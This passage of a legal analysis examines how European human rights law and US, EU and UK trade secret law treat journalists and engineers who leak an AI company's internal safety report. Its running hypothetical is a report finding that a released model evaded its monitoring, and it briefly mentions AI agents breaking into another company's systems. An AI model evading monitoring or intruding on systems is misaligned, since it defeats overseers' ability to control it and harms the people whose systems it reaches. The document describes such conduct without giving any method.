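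The Court relied on the general right to free expression at work and did not decide whether the researcher was a whistleblower. The labour lawyer Margarita Miñarro Yanini criticised this choice in 2025. *Protection of employees reporting on environmental risks arising from industrial activities* calls the general right "a solution, but not the appropriate one". The facts of the case therefore help an engineer in a similar position more than the Court's reasoning does. The researcher waited fourteen years for the judgment, which awarded damages for the injury to him but rejected his claim for financial loss.

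In *Boronyák v. Hungary* (2024), by contrast, the Court found no violation of Article 10. An actor had to pay a fine for telling journalists the terms of his contract, in breach of a confidentiality clause. The Court did not consider this whistleblowing, partly because he had not been trying to expose any wrongdoing. A confidentiality clause can therefore defeat an Article 10 argument when the secret matters mainly to the two parties.

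In both Armenian cases, the complaint was against the state, whose courts had failed to protect the applicant. Article 10 does not give an employee a direct claim against a private company. *Case Law Update*, by the British law firm Rollits, explains that an employee in the UK can instead argue that a dismissal was unfair because it breached Article 10 rights.

### Publishers under Article 10

The six criteria exist because employees owe their employers a duty of loyalty and discretion. Journalists owe the company no such duty, and the Court applies a separate, more generous test to them. In *Fressoz and Roire v. France* (1999), the satirical newspaper Le Canard enchaîné printed extracts from the tax assessments of the head of Peugeot, which showed large pay rises during a dispute over workers' wages. French courts convicted two of its journalists of handling photocopies that came from a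 breach of professional secrecy. The Grand Chamber unanimously found a violation. It held that Article 10 protects journalists who report on matters of general interest, provided they act in good faith, on an accurate factual basis and according to the ethics of their profession. The case was easier to decide than most AI leak cases would be, however, because local taxpayers could already consult lists showing people's taxable income.

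*Éditions Plon v. France* (2004), which the dissenters in *Halet* discussed at length, separates the two roles even more clearly. The publisher had released a book by President Mitterrand's doctor and a journalist about how the president had concealed his cancer. The Court accepted a temporary ban on the book soon after Mitterrand's death but not a permanent one. It stressed that its ruling did not release doctors from medical confidentiality. In the United States, by contrast, even a short ban on publication faces the heavy presumption.

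Publishers can lose, though, as in *Stoll v. Switzerland* (2007). A Swiss newspaper had printed parts of a confidential paper by the Swiss ambassador in Washington about talks on compensation for Holocaust victims. The Grand Chamber upheld the journalist's fine of 800 francs by twelve votes to five. It considered the interests on each side, the Swiss courts' review of the case, the journalist's conduct and the severity of the penalty. The subject was clearly important, but the leak came at a delicate point in the talks, and the judges found the articles sensational and misleadingly selective. The newspaper would have been in a much stronger position if it had reported the same document fairly.

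*Charki v. France* (2025) resembles *Bartnicki*. A former interior minister's daughter complained that a newspaper had printed transcripts of her phone calls with her father, recorded during judicial proceedings against him. According to EMR's *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Media Services* (2026), the Court found that publication served the general interest and did not violate her right to private life. The press thus has some room to print private conversations in Europe too, at least when they concern public figures.

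In LuxLeaks, the Luxembourg court treated the journalist and his sources differently. The journalist, E.P., had asked A.D. for the first set of files, but the court acquitted him because it found that he had not taken part in the breaches of secrecy. At the same trial, it convicted the two employees who had supplied him.

### The publisher of the engineer's report

Version C of the hypothetical leak is the closest to *Bartnicki*, because an outside hacker broke the law and posted the report publicly online, where the reporter found it. In versions A and B, the reporter deals directly with the person who breaks the rules. That contact matters little if the engineer acts alone and the reporter only receives the file, but it matters a great deal if the reporter suggested borrowing the colleague's login, because the reporter would then have taken part in the illegality.

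The company's best argument concerns the second fact, lawful access. Trade secret law can make it unlawful merely to acquire a secret if one has reason to know that someone obtained it improperly. The company can therefore argue that a reporter who knowingly accepts the file has not obtained it lawfully. But if courts accepted this argument, *Bartnicki* would do little against any trade secret claim, because the statute itself would remove the protection. A publisher can also point out that the defendants in *Bartnicki* had reason to know the recording was illegal.

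The finding that a company released a model that evaded its monitoring is plainly a matter of public concern. The narrower test in Breyer's concurrence is harder to pass, because Kane had spoken about blowing up porches, whereas the engineer's report describes a weakness that might lead to harm later. A report showing that the model had attacked other companies' computers would fit it better. The users' conversations are the weakest part of the publisher's case under either opinion, because the users did nothing to lose their privacy.

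Under Article 10, the publisher would mostly need to follow the lesson of *Stoll* by reporting accurately what the test measured, including the company's answer and not implying that the model is out of control unless the document shows this. Leaving out the technical passage would help here, as it does against a trade secret claim. In version C, it would also help that the file is already public. A publisher that takes these steps has a good chance of winning in Strasbourg, though it may first have to pay for several rounds of litigation in its own country.

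### The engineer under both tests

In the United States, the First Amendment gives the engineer almost no help. It restrains the government, so it does not stop a private company from dismissing someone. It also does not usually release people from their promises. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed a man to sue two newspapers that had promised him anonymity and then named him, reasoning that the press must obey laws that apply to everyone. A company can make the same argument about an engineer's non-disclosure agreement. In version B, the engineer also falls under the exclusion for people who obtain information unlawfully.

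If an engineer in Europe asked a court to apply the six criteria, the choice of reporting channel would probably cause the most trouble. *Halet* allowed direct contact with the media because the employer's lawful, normal business was itself the problem. An AI company could argue that a safety fault is different because managers can fix it, so the engineer should have told them. In *Bathellier v. France* (2010), the Court rejected the complaint of an energy company employee who had written to a state official about dangerous electricity networks. In *Halet*, the Court cited that case as an example of an employee bypassing internal channels without a convincing explanation.

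The engineer's position improves considerably if they reported the result internally, as the Armenian researcher did, and the company released the model anyway. It also improves if they can show a real risk of retaliation, for example with evidence like Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of receiving a formal warning after he sent a security memo to OpenAI's board.

Authenticity should be easy to establish because the document is genuine, but the engineer ought to check whether a later test gave a different result. In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), the Court accepted that a doctor had sound motives for reporting suspected euthanasia at his hospital, but he lost because he had not checked his information properly. Good faith depends on the engineer's motives, and selling the report would defeat their claim or come close to doing so. In *Norman v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Court refused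 whistleblower status to a prison officer who took money from a journalist. An engineer who leaks shortly before joining a competitor would also have their motives questioned.

The strength of the public interest would depend on which category the release belongs to. The engineer would call it lawful but reprehensible, like the understaffed care in *Heinisch*. The company would say that experts disagree about how much the fault matters, which would put the report in the weakest category. A public promise to fix such faults before release would help the engineer, since breaking a safety promise is easier to call reprehensible than taking a disputed risk. It should also help the engineer that the danger is new and that few people outside the company could discover it.

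A court would weigh against disclosure the harm to the company, its staff and its users, and any harm to the public from the technical passage, for example if it helped others build models that evade monitoring. The engineer can reduce all of these harms by removing material before handing over the report. The borrowed login in version B would also weigh against the engineer, but it would not necessarily be decisive, because Halet won despite convictions that included theft and fraudulent access to a computer system.

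Finally, the court would look at the penalty. The Strasbourg judges regard dismissal without notice as the heaviest sanction in labour law, and in *Halet* they objected to a fine of only 1,000 euros. A prison sentence would be very difficult to defend if the other criteria favoured the engineer. The hacker in version C could not rely on these criteria, since they protect people who depend on an employer and owe it loyalty.

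### Lawful dangers

For publishers, neither system requires the leaked document to reveal a crime. Bartnicki and Kane were discussing a labour dispute, and the Peugeot chief's pay was legal. The two systems differ in how they protect sources. American law protects sources at private companies mainly through statutes. Where a statute covers only disclosures about breaches of the law, as the trade secret immunity does, an engineer who leaks evidence of lawful conduct has no constitutional test to rely on. In Europe, *Halet* requires national courts to ask whether the lawful conduct was bad enough, or controversial enough, to justify the leak.

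This difference matters a lot for frontier AI because companies have often made safety commitments that no law requires them to keep. Protection also depends on where the engineer works. Someone at a laboratory in London or Paris can rely on Article 10 in court, but a colleague who leaks the same report from the company's San Francisco office cannot, even if a European newspaper publishes it.

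## Trade secret law in the United States

An American company suing over a leaked safety report would probably start with the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), which first let private owners of trade secrets sue under federal law. Congress modelled the claim on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which 48 states have adopted in some form, as Sandeen and Mylly explain. The DTSA did not replace those state laws, and companies usually sue under both. The DTSA has no general public interest defence, so publishers have to dispute an element of the claim or rely on the First Amendment. Sources have a narrow immunity that does not cover leaks to the press.

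### Whether a safety finding can be a trade secret

The DTSA covers almost every kind of business, scientific and technical information, so a test report can contain trade secrets. The company can easily show that it took reasonable measures to protect the report if it limited access and made staff sign non-disclosure agreements. Showing the report to an outside auditor in confidence would not normally change that. The company would find it harder to show that the information's value comes from its secrecy, a requirement the Act calls "independent economic value".

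In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto objected to the Environmental Protection Agency using and disclosing health and safety data that the company had submitted about its pesticides. The Supreme Court accepted that the data were Monsanto's property to the extent that state law made them trade secrets. They gave the company an advantage over rivals, who would otherwise have to pay for their own tests. In a footnote, the Court reasoned that if disclosure reveals a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the loss is not the taking of a trade secret, because it comes from customers valuing the product less rather than from the company losing an edge over its competitors.

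*Monsanto* was about government compensation, so it does not settle what the DTSA means, but its reasoning fits the hypothetical engineer's report very well. If the company complains that customers and regulators would trust the model less once they knew it had evaded monitoring, it is describing the kind of loss the footnote excludes.

The company has a better argument that the rest of the report is a trade secret. Under the official commentary on the Uniform Act, negative results can be trade secrets, such as long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. A rival could save months by learning which training method produced the evasion, or why the monitor missed it. The test questions and scoring methods could be valuable in the same way.

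A company's trade secret claim over an incident report is strongest while the security hole it describes is open, and weakens once the company fixes it. This is because the DTSA refers to anyone who could obtain economic value from the information, and that could include a criminal who learns of the hole. The company would find it hard to argue that the time it took to notice an intrusion, or the number of systems affected, is commercially valuable. OpenAI published figures of this kind about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, so it would struggle to claim that similar facts about another incident were trade secrets.

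A company that calls the whole report a secret may also have its lawsuit dismissed. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that specialises in these disputes, notes that a growing number of courts expect a complaint to identify the secret with "sufficient particularity". It warns that companies risk dismissal if they fail to separate proprietary training data, new architectures and unpublished code from what the field already knows. A publisher that left out the technical passage could use this rule to end a lawsuit early, because the company would have to identify a secret in what the publisher printed.

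### What the recipient knew

Improper means under the Defend Trade Secrets Act include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and electronic espionage, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery. A person who receives a trade secret is liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that it was improperly obtained or disclosed.

How the report got out affects when a reporter becomes liable. In version B, where the engineer used a colleague's login, and in version C, where a hacker broke in, someone had already used improper means to get the report. A reporter who knows this may be liable simply for acquiring it. In version A, the engineer had the report legitimately and did wrong only by passing it on. The company can argue that the reporter acquired it through that breach, but it has a safer claim once the reporter publishes, under the Act's separate rule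 on disclosure.

The Act considers what the reporter knew at the time of disclosure. When the reporter asks a company for comment, its lawyers can establish that knowledge by replying that the leaked report is confidential and that an employee took it without permission. Asking for comment strengthens a publisher's position under Article 10, but in the United States such a reply makes it almost impossible to plead ignorance.

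Elon Musk's xAI lost a lawsuit against OpenAI, another frontier AI company, in June 2026 because it did not meet the requirement to show the recipient's own wrongdoing. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. According to xAI, two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, took source code and other files around the time they accepted their offers. xAI sued Li in August and OpenAI a month later. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again.

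xAI had alleged that an OpenAI recruiter wrote to the departing employees on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and that they downloaded files while negotiating their jobs. Lin found that this did not support a plausible inference that OpenAI had encouraged theft. xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the files or made the jobs depend on them. Beck Reed Riden points out that xAI had also damaged its own case. It had obtained an order keeping Li out of OpenAI, which then withdrew his offer, so xAI could not easily argue that OpenAI had used anything he took.

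The amended complaint relied partly on OpenAI's questions to Li about his earlier work. Lin called such questions "a routine part of the hiring process" (MLex, *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI*, 2026). She also found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed secrets (Reuters, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). On 15 June she dismissed the case without allowing another amendment. She wrote that ruling otherwise could make employers liable whenever they asked a candidate about past work (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

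Reporters could argue by analogy that asking an engineer an open question about their work is not inducement. Asking for a named internal report would be much closer to it. However, the ruling for OpenAI is one trial judge's decision about hiring, and it helps a reporter defend a conversation more than an article. OpenAI won because xAI could not connect the files to anything OpenAI had done, whereas a newspaper that prints extracts from a report creates that connection by publishing them.

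### Theft of trade secrets as a crime

Section 1832 of the federal criminal code, enacted in 1996, covers stealing or copying a trade secret without authorisation, and receiving or possessing one knowing that it was stolen. It also covers attempts and conspiracies. Courts have held that on attempt and conspiracy charges the information need not be a trade secret, as long as the defendant believed it was. An engineer accused of conspiring with a reporter therefore could not rely only on the argument that a safety finding has no commercial value.

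Criminal trade secret law has two intent elements, injury to the owner and economic benefit to someone else, that help protect leakers and journalists. Injury is easy to prove against almost any leaker, since an engineer who leaks knows the story will hurt the company. Economic benefit is harder to prove. A prosecutor could argue that a newspaper profits from a scoop through subscriptions and advertising, but readers are paying for news, not for the use of the secret. A criminal case also requires actual knowledge, while "reason to know" is enough in a civil case.

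Prosecutors tend to charge people very different from the engineer. In 2024 they charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing secrets about its AI infrastructure while he was secretly working with companies in China. *United States v. Genovese* (2005) is more relevant to version C. William Genovese found Microsoft source code that others had leaked online and offered it for sale on his website. A federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the charge, reasoning that a secret can survive an illicit release if it has not become generally known. A reporter who downloads the hacker's file does much the same as Genovese but does not offer it for sale, and that difference makes a prosecution hard to imagine.

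Economic espionage, a separate offence under section 1831, does not require an economic benefit, but prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

### The immunity in section 1833(b)

Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, proposed the whistleblower immunity that Congress added to the DTSA. In *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection*, he argued that broad non-disclosure agreements and the threat of a lawsuit deterred employees from reporting fraud, and that an employee could not safely show the evidence even to a lawyer. He wanted to let employees give secrets to people who would keep them confidential. He drew on the False Claims Act, under which people who sue over fraud on the government's behalf first file their complaints under seal. Senators Charles Grassley and Patrick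 Leahy added the provision to the bill in early 2016.

This origin explains why the press is missing. The immunity rests on the idea that the owner loses nothing legitimate when a secret goes to an official or a lawyer who must keep it confidential, and a newspaper cannot promise that. Each part of section 1833(b) reflects the same compromise:

- Liability: an individual is immune under every federal and state trade secret law, in both civil and criminal cases. The text does not mention contract law, so a company can try suing for breach of a non-disclosure agreement instead.
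- Recipient: the disclosure must go "in confidence" to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer. The word "indirectly" might cover a report passed on through an intermediary. It cannot cover a newspaper article that an official happens to read, because that is not a disclosure in confidence.
- Purpose: the individual must act solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who gives a lawyer the file partly to prepare a leak may lose the immunity.
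- Court filings: the protection for documents filed under seal extends to employees who sue over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation. They may show the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms.
- Notice: employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. If they do not, they cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that person under the Act.
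- Limits: the immunity does not excuse conduct that is otherwise illegal, such as the borrowed login in version B.

Although the release was legal, the immunity covers reports of a "suspected" violation, so the engineer does not have to be right. If the company had publicly promised to fix monitoring failures before release, the engineer might suspect that it had deceived consumers or investors. They could then take the report in confidence to the Federal Trade Commission or the Securities and Exchange Commission. If they only think the release was dangerous, the immunity doesn't apply, even if they go to an official.

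Courts have interpreted the immunity inconsistently. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken boxes of documents from its offices and given them to his lawyer. The judge refused to dismiss the case, treating the immunity as a defence that the employee had to support with facts, and there was not yet evidence of what the documents contained or whether he planned a whistleblower suit. Menell's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* criticises the ruling because the immunity is meant to reassure people before they consult a lawyer, and it reassures them much less if they must litigate to establish it.

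Other judges have ended such claims early. In *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed a drug company's counterclaim against a former employee who had disclosed its documents to her lawyer during her employment lawsuit. In *FirstEnergy v. Pircio* (2021), a court in Ohio applied the immunity to a contractor's employee who had given the energy company's documents to his lawyer for a complaint to the securities regulator. All three cases involved lawyers rather than journalists.

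An older and vaguer exception might cover disclosure of a danger that breaks no law. The *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), an influential summary of American law written by legal scholars, describes a privilege to disclose another person's trade secret. It says courts are likely to recognise the privilege for information relevant to public health or safety, or to other matters of substantial public concern, depending on the purpose of the disclosure and how the person got the information. This is the closest American trade secret law comes to the European public interest exception, and it appears to cover the engineer in version A. But courts have seldom applied it, it is not in the DTSA, and a company would argue that Congress chose a much narrower rule in 2016, so an engineer would be unwise to rely on it.

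### Orders against publication

American courts ordinarily consider the public interest before granting an injunction. Sandeen and Mylly add that a court order can count as government action under the First Amendment even when it enforces a private agreement, so a company cannot avoid constitutional limits on the order just because it is a private party.

Publishers have done well in court when their stories were of obvious public importance. In 1994, a South Dakota court stopped CBS from broadcasting footage that a worker had recorded with a hidden camera inside a meat-packing plant. The plant's owner said the footage would reveal trade secrets. Justice Harry Blackmun of the Supreme Court, acting alone, lifted the order in *CBS v. Davis*. He considered the predicted harm too speculative and noted that the owner could seek damages afterwards if CBS had broken the law.

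*Ford v. Lane* (1999) is even closer to an AI leak. Robert Lane, a student who ran a website about Ford, received confidential documents from Ford insiders and published material on quality problems with a Mustang engine and on the company's plans for fuel economy and emissions. Ford asked a federal court in Michigan to stop him from publishing more. Judge Nancy Edmunds found that Lane had probably violated the state's trade secret law and knew that his sources were breaking their duty of secrecy, but she refused to bar him from disclosing the secrets. Lane had never promised Ford confidentiality, and she held that neither Ford's commercial interest nor the way he had obtained the documents could justify a prior restraint.

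In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that the strict rule against prior restraints did not apply to an order barring a man from publishing a trade secret. The association licensed the encryption that stopped people from copying films on DVD, and Andrew Bunner had posted DeCSS, a program that defeated it, on his website. A trial judge ordered him to remove the program, but a lower appeal court overturned the order as a prior restraint. The Supreme Court assumed that Bunner knew or should have known that someone had obtained the secret improperly. On that basis, it reasoned that the order targeted how he had acquired the secret and not his message.

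The court distinguished *Bartnicki*, the intercepted call case, because the program conveyed technical information and contributed nothing to a public debate. The Supreme Court sent the case back, and in 2004 the appeal court lifted the order against Bunner on other grounds, finding that the program had spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret.

The engineer's finding that the company released a model that evaded monitoring resembles Ford's engine problems, and even the reasoning in *Bunner* leaves room to publish it. The technical passage in the engineer's report resembles DeCSS, so a judge who followed *Bunner* could order a newspaper to leave it out. A judge who followed *Ford* would probably refuse to block publication of either part. In version C, the 2004 ruling would also help the newspaper if many people had already copied the hacker's file.

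### Property remedy or prior restraint

Scholars have argued over these injunctions since the 1990s. Defenders argue that a trade secret is property, as *Monsanto* accepted, and that courts routinely order people to stop using other people's property. Richard Epstein, a legal scholar at Chicago, defended this view in *Privacy, Publication, and the First Amendment* (2000), and Andrew Beckerman-Rodau made a similar case on economic grounds the following year. The defenders' strongest practical point is that a secret cannot be restored after publication, and damages are a poor substitute for an injunction when the publisher is a student with a website. On this view, *Ford* left the company with a right it could not enforce.

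Mark Lemley and Eugene Volokh argued in *Freedom of Speech and Injunctions in Intellectual Property Cases* (1998) that calling something property does not settle whether a judge may silence a speaker before trial. They compared it with libel, where American courts generally refuse to block a false story before trial even though it can destroy a reputation that took decades to build. They objected mostly to preliminary injunctions, which judges issue quickly and sometimes wrongly, and were more willing to accept an injunction after a full trial.

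Copyright law, where injunctions against publication are common, supports the property view less than defenders of that view often suggest. Sandeen and Mylly note that the Supreme Court has spared copyright from First Amendment scrutiny because the law allows fair use, which lets people quote protected work for purposes such as news reporting. Trade secret law has no equivalent. Copyright also lets people report the facts in a document in their own words, but the facts themselves can be trade secrets.

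Pamela Samuelson's *Principles for Resolving Conflicts Between Trade Secrets and the First Amendment* (2007) narrowed the disagreement by distinguishing between defendants. Most trade secret defendants have agreed to keep the secret or have stolen it, and an order against them raises few free speech problems. Samuelson was concerned with third parties who took no part in the wrong and want to publish something of public importance. This seems the right distinction, and it is roughly the one *Ford* drew. Under it, a court could order the engineer to hand back the file and say nothing more about it, while the newspaper remained free to print what it had.

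Publishers face a risk because not every judge accepts the distinction. In 2005 a California judge, James Kleinberg, compared websites that had published leaked Apple product plans to a "fence" who deals in stolen goods, and said that trade secret law had no exception for journalists (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Judge rules state trade secret law trumps First Amendment*, 2005). An appeal court overturned the ruling the next year in *O'Grady v. Superior Court*.

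### Apple v. Prosser

Apple is suing a publisher again. In July 2025 it brought claims under the DTSA and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against Jon Prosser, who runs a technology YouTube channel, and Michael Ramacciotti. Ramacciotti had been staying with Ethan Lipnik, an Apple engineer, since fired, who had a company iPhone running unreleased software. Apple alleges that Ramacciotti tracked Lipnik's location to find out when he would be away, got his passcode and showed the software to Prosser on a video call. Prosser then published videos with recreated images of the new design.

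The facts resemble version B, with a passcode in place of a login. The main dispute is about inducement. Relying on Ramacciotti's account, Apple says Prosser proposed the plan and promised to find a way to pay Ramacciotti. Apple seeks damages and an order forbidding further disclosure.

Prosser missed his deadline to respond to Apple's lawsuit. In October 2025 the court entered a default, which allowed the case to proceed without his defence (9to5Mac's *Jon Prosser misses deadline, Apple lawsuit to move ahead without his representation*). He hired a lawyer in April 2026, nine months after Apple sued. On 9 June the two sides asked the court to set the default aside, and Prosser agreed to produce documents and testify under oath (MacRumors' *Apple Agrees to Let Jon Prosser Formally Contest iOS 26 Leak Lawsuit* (2026)). Judge James Donato granted the request (9to5Mac's *Prosser denies conspiring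 to steal Apple secrets in lawsuit response, blames Ramacciotti*).

In *Answer and Affirmative Defenses of Jon Prosser* (2026), filed on 2 July, Prosser denies planning anything with Ramacciotti or knowing whose phone it was. He admits recording the call and later giving Ramacciotti a share of his advertising revenue to keep their contact exclusive, but says he broke off contact after learning how Ramacciotti had got the information. He compares his videos to what "any news organization" would do with an exclusive, but he does not invoke the First Amendment in any of his ten defences. One defence is that earlier publications had already described the alleged secrets.

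In October Prosser's lawyers added that the software cannot be a trade secret now that Apple has released it (AppleInsider's *Prosser's lawyers try arguing that iOS 26 isn't a trade secret anymore* (2026)). That is a reasonable objection to an order against future disclosure but a weak one to the claim for damages, which depends on whether the design was secret when he published it.

The case may therefore have little bearing on safety reporting, because a phone's new design is not a danger to the public and the payment to Ramacciotti would weaken any publisher's defence. It does show that a large technology company will sue a small publisher, and how much delay can harm someone without a lawyer. *Jon Prosser Seeks One-Year Trial Delay in Apple Trade Secrets Case* (Levytam, 2026) reports that, by 4 December 2026, Apple was asking for a trial date in June 2027 and Prosser for about another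 year to gather evidence.

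## Trade secret law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European Union law has a public interest exception that American trade secret law lacks. Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), lists four situations in which a court must dismiss a company's claim, and two of them could cover a leak to the press. Both are broadly worded, but there is little case law applying them to journalists. In one French case, a judge let a news site keep its articles online but banned it from publishing more. The United Kingdom implemented the directive while it was still a member state but did not copy the exceptions into its own law.

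### What Article 5 covers

Exception (a) applies when a person acquired, used or disclosed the secret to exercise the right to freedom of expression and information in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including media freedom. Exception (b) applies when the person revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity and acted to protect the general public interest. The other two exceptions protect workers who inform their representatives and anyone who defends a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises.

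Article 5 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive covers acquiring a secret as well as disclosing it. An engineer who copies a test report and a reporter who accepts the copy can therefore both rely on Article 5 before anything is published.

Exception (a) sets no condition about motive or content. Read literally, it would let a newspaper print a competitor's recipe. Courts are unlikely to go that far, because the Charter also protects property and the freedom to run a business, and it allows proportionate limits on all these rights. More plausibly, judges must weigh the publication against the secrecy, much as they do under Article 10 of the European Convention. The directive's preamble supports the press by singling out investigative journalism and the protection of journalists' sources. But preambles are not binding, as *Balancing Interests in Trade Secrets Protection under EU Law* (Korycińska-Rządca,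 2026) points out. The paper also finds that the directive requires courts to balance interests without clear guidance on how to do so. It is about employees who want to change jobs, but publishers face the same uncertainty.

Exception (b) fits the engineer best, though a publisher would probably plead it too. It does not require the disclosure to have been necessary, so the engineer need not prove that leaking was the only way to expose the problem. Lawmakers seem to have dropped that condition on purpose, since it appeared in the Commission's original proposal for exception (b) and applies to the exception for workers' representatives. The preamble is a little stricter, referring to disclosures that reveal "directly relevant" misconduct. The finding that the model evaded monitoring would meet that description, but the technical passage that rivals could use probably would not.

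Article 5 blocks only the remedies that the directive provides. It does not excuse the borrowed login in version B or settle a data protection complaint. The company could also sue the engineer for breaking the non-disclosure agreement. Korycińska-Rządca explains that member states may protect secrets more strongly than the directive requires, but only if they respect its safeguards, including Article 5. The engineer could argue that a contract claim over the same disclosure gets around those safeguards, but it is unclear how far a court would accept this.

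### Misconduct when the release was lawful

The hypothetical company broke no law by releasing the model, so the engineer has to show misconduct or wrongdoing. The directive doesn't define either word, but since it lists them alongside illegal activity, they ought to cover something more. The German government took that view in the explanatory memorandum to its proposed law, which said that misconduct could include unethical but lawful behaviour, such as child labour in countries that permit it and the systematic, dishonest avoidance of tax. *Halet*, in which the European Court of Human Rights protected a source who had revealed lawful tax arrangements, also supports this reading.

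Taking a risk is not always unethical, however. The company would say that it knew about the weakness, judged it acceptable and released the model, as companies do with other products that have known faults. The engineer could argue misconduct fairly easily if the report also shows that the company had told customers its monitoring worked, or had promised to fix such faults before release. That would be much harder if the report shows only one bad result on a test whose importance experts dispute.

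In that weaker case, the publisher should rely on exception (a), which requires no wrongdoing by the company. The engineer can rely on it too, because freedom of expression also protects people who are not journalists. But a court would probably consider the engineer's duty of loyalty to the company, which the publisher does not have.

### Proof and good faith

The directive does not allocate the burden of proof for the exceptions, so national rules of procedure determine it. The company normally has to prove that it holds a trade secret and that the defendant acquired, used or disclosed it unlawfully. A defendant who relies on an exception normally has to prove the facts behind it. For exception (b), those facts include the defendant's purpose. An engineer could show it with evidence that they had earlier given warnings internally, received no payment, and removed names and technical details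 from the file.

The preamble also allows courts to excuse a person who had every reason to believe in good faith that their conduct met the directive's criteria. This could help an engineer who misjudged how serious the fault was, but the engineer cannot count on it because courts are not required to be lenient. The directive separately lets member states limit the damages that employees owe, but only if they acted without intent, and the engineer copied the report deliberately.

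### Germany

Section 5 of Germany's Trade Secrets Act of 2019 is wider than the exceptions in the EU Trade Secrets Directive. It permits any disclosure that protects a legitimate interest and gives the directive's exceptions as examples, so a court can accept other reasons.

The German rule on wrongdoing covers unlawful acts and "professional or other misconduct". It requires the disclosure to be suited to protecting the general public interest, whereas the directive requires the person to have acted for that purpose. The government's draft had referred to the person's intention, but parliament removed the reference. An engineer who was angry with a manager, or about to leave for another job, is therefore in a better position in Germany than under the directive's wording. A company could argue that Germany departed from the directive, and a court might then apply the directive's purpose test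 to the German rule.

German law also makes some breaches of the Act a crime, with up to three years in prison in ordinary cases. Section 5 applies to these offences too. In addition, journalists do not become accomplices to a source's offence if all they do is receive, evaluate or publish the secret. This is one of the clearest protections for the press in any of the laws that can apply to a leak, but it would not cover a reporter who suggested using the colleague's login.

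### France

Article L. 151-8 of the French Commercial Code, which dates from 2018, follows the directive more closely. The holder of a trade secret cannot enforce it against someone who disclosed it to exercise freedom of expression, including the freedom of the press. The exception for wrongdoing covers illegal activity, fault and reprehensible behaviour, and expressly includes people who use France's whistleblower law. The person must have acted to protect the general interest and in good faith, a condition that the directive mentions only in its preamble.

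The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, has interpreted the exception for legitimate interests in disputes between companies. In *Chambre commerciale — 5 février 2025* (2025), the pizza chain Speed Rabbit Pizza and one of its franchisees filed an internal Domino's guide in court to prove unfair competition. An appeal court ordered them to pay Domino's 30,000 euros for breaching a trade secret. The Cour de cassation overturned that award because the appeal court had not asked whether the guide was indispensable to proving the claim and whether the intrusion on secrecy was strictly proportionate. It had set out the same test in *Chambre commerciale — 5 juin 2024* (2024).

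That test comes from the right to a fair trial, so a company could not simply apply it to a newspaper. It would help a dismissed engineer who needed to show the report to a judge.

The Domino's document, a 23-page guide to evaluating shops with advice for franchisees on running them better, also shows how easily information can qualify as a trade secret in Europe. A fact sheet on the French appeal courts' website, *réparation préjudices atteinte secret des affaires* (2024), explains that the information need not be technical or sophisticated, and that the content of negotiations with suppliers can qualify. A frontier AI company would probably persuade a French court that at least part of the test report is a trade secret. The case would then depend on the exceptions, whereas an American publisher would focus on showing that the safety finding was never a trade secret.

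### The United Kingdom

The UK implemented the directive through the Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018, which are still in force. They copy its definition of a trade secret and its rules on remedies, but they contain no equivalent of Article 5. The government considered existing law to give the necessary protection already. Under the regulations, acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret is unlawful if it is a breach of confidence, the older claim that English judges developed. A defendant therefore has to rely on the public interest defence in the law of confidence.

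The regulations reflect the exceptions in two places. A company can obtain wider remedies through an action for breach of confidence only if those remedies comply with the directive's safeguards, including Article 5. Courts considering an interim order must also take account of the public interest and fundamental rights. Both provisions would help a British publisher, but neither is as clear as the directive's instruction to dismiss the claim. British courts also no longer have to follow new rulings on Article 5 from the EU's Court of Justice.

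In the UK, section 2 of the National Security Act 2023 also makes it a crime to obtain, keep or disclose a trade secret without authorisation if the person knew, or ought to have known, that they were not authorised. The maximum sentence is 14 years, and there is no public interest defence. The offence applies only if the person acts for or on behalf of a foreign power, or intends to benefit one. An engineer who gives the report to a British newspaper does neither, even though foreign intelligence services will read the article.

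The risk is greater if a foreign state is involved in the leak itself, for example if an engineer gives the file to a foreign government's broadcaster. In version C, the hacker might be working for a foreign state. A reporter who downloads the file from a public page does not act on that state's behalf, but one who negotiates with the hacker for an exclusive, or agrees to time the story to suit the hacker, comes closer to committing the offence.

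### Altice v. Reflets.info

In 2022 the ransomware group Hive stole data from Altice, the billionaire Patrick Drahi's telecoms and media group, and posted some of it online when Altice refused to pay. Reflets.info, a small French investigative site, used the files for a series of articles in September. They described Altice's financial arrangements and Drahi's art collection, property and private flights, including one that cost 69,300 euros.

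Altice sued on 21 September. According to IPI (2022), a press freedom organisation, the company asked the commercial court in Nanterre to order the removal of the articles, with a penalty of 500 euros for each day of delay, and to forbid any media outlet from using the same information. It also accused Reflets of helping the hackers by adding to the pressure to pay the ransom. Reflets replied that the articles served the public interest, contained no trade secrets and left out sensitive personal details.

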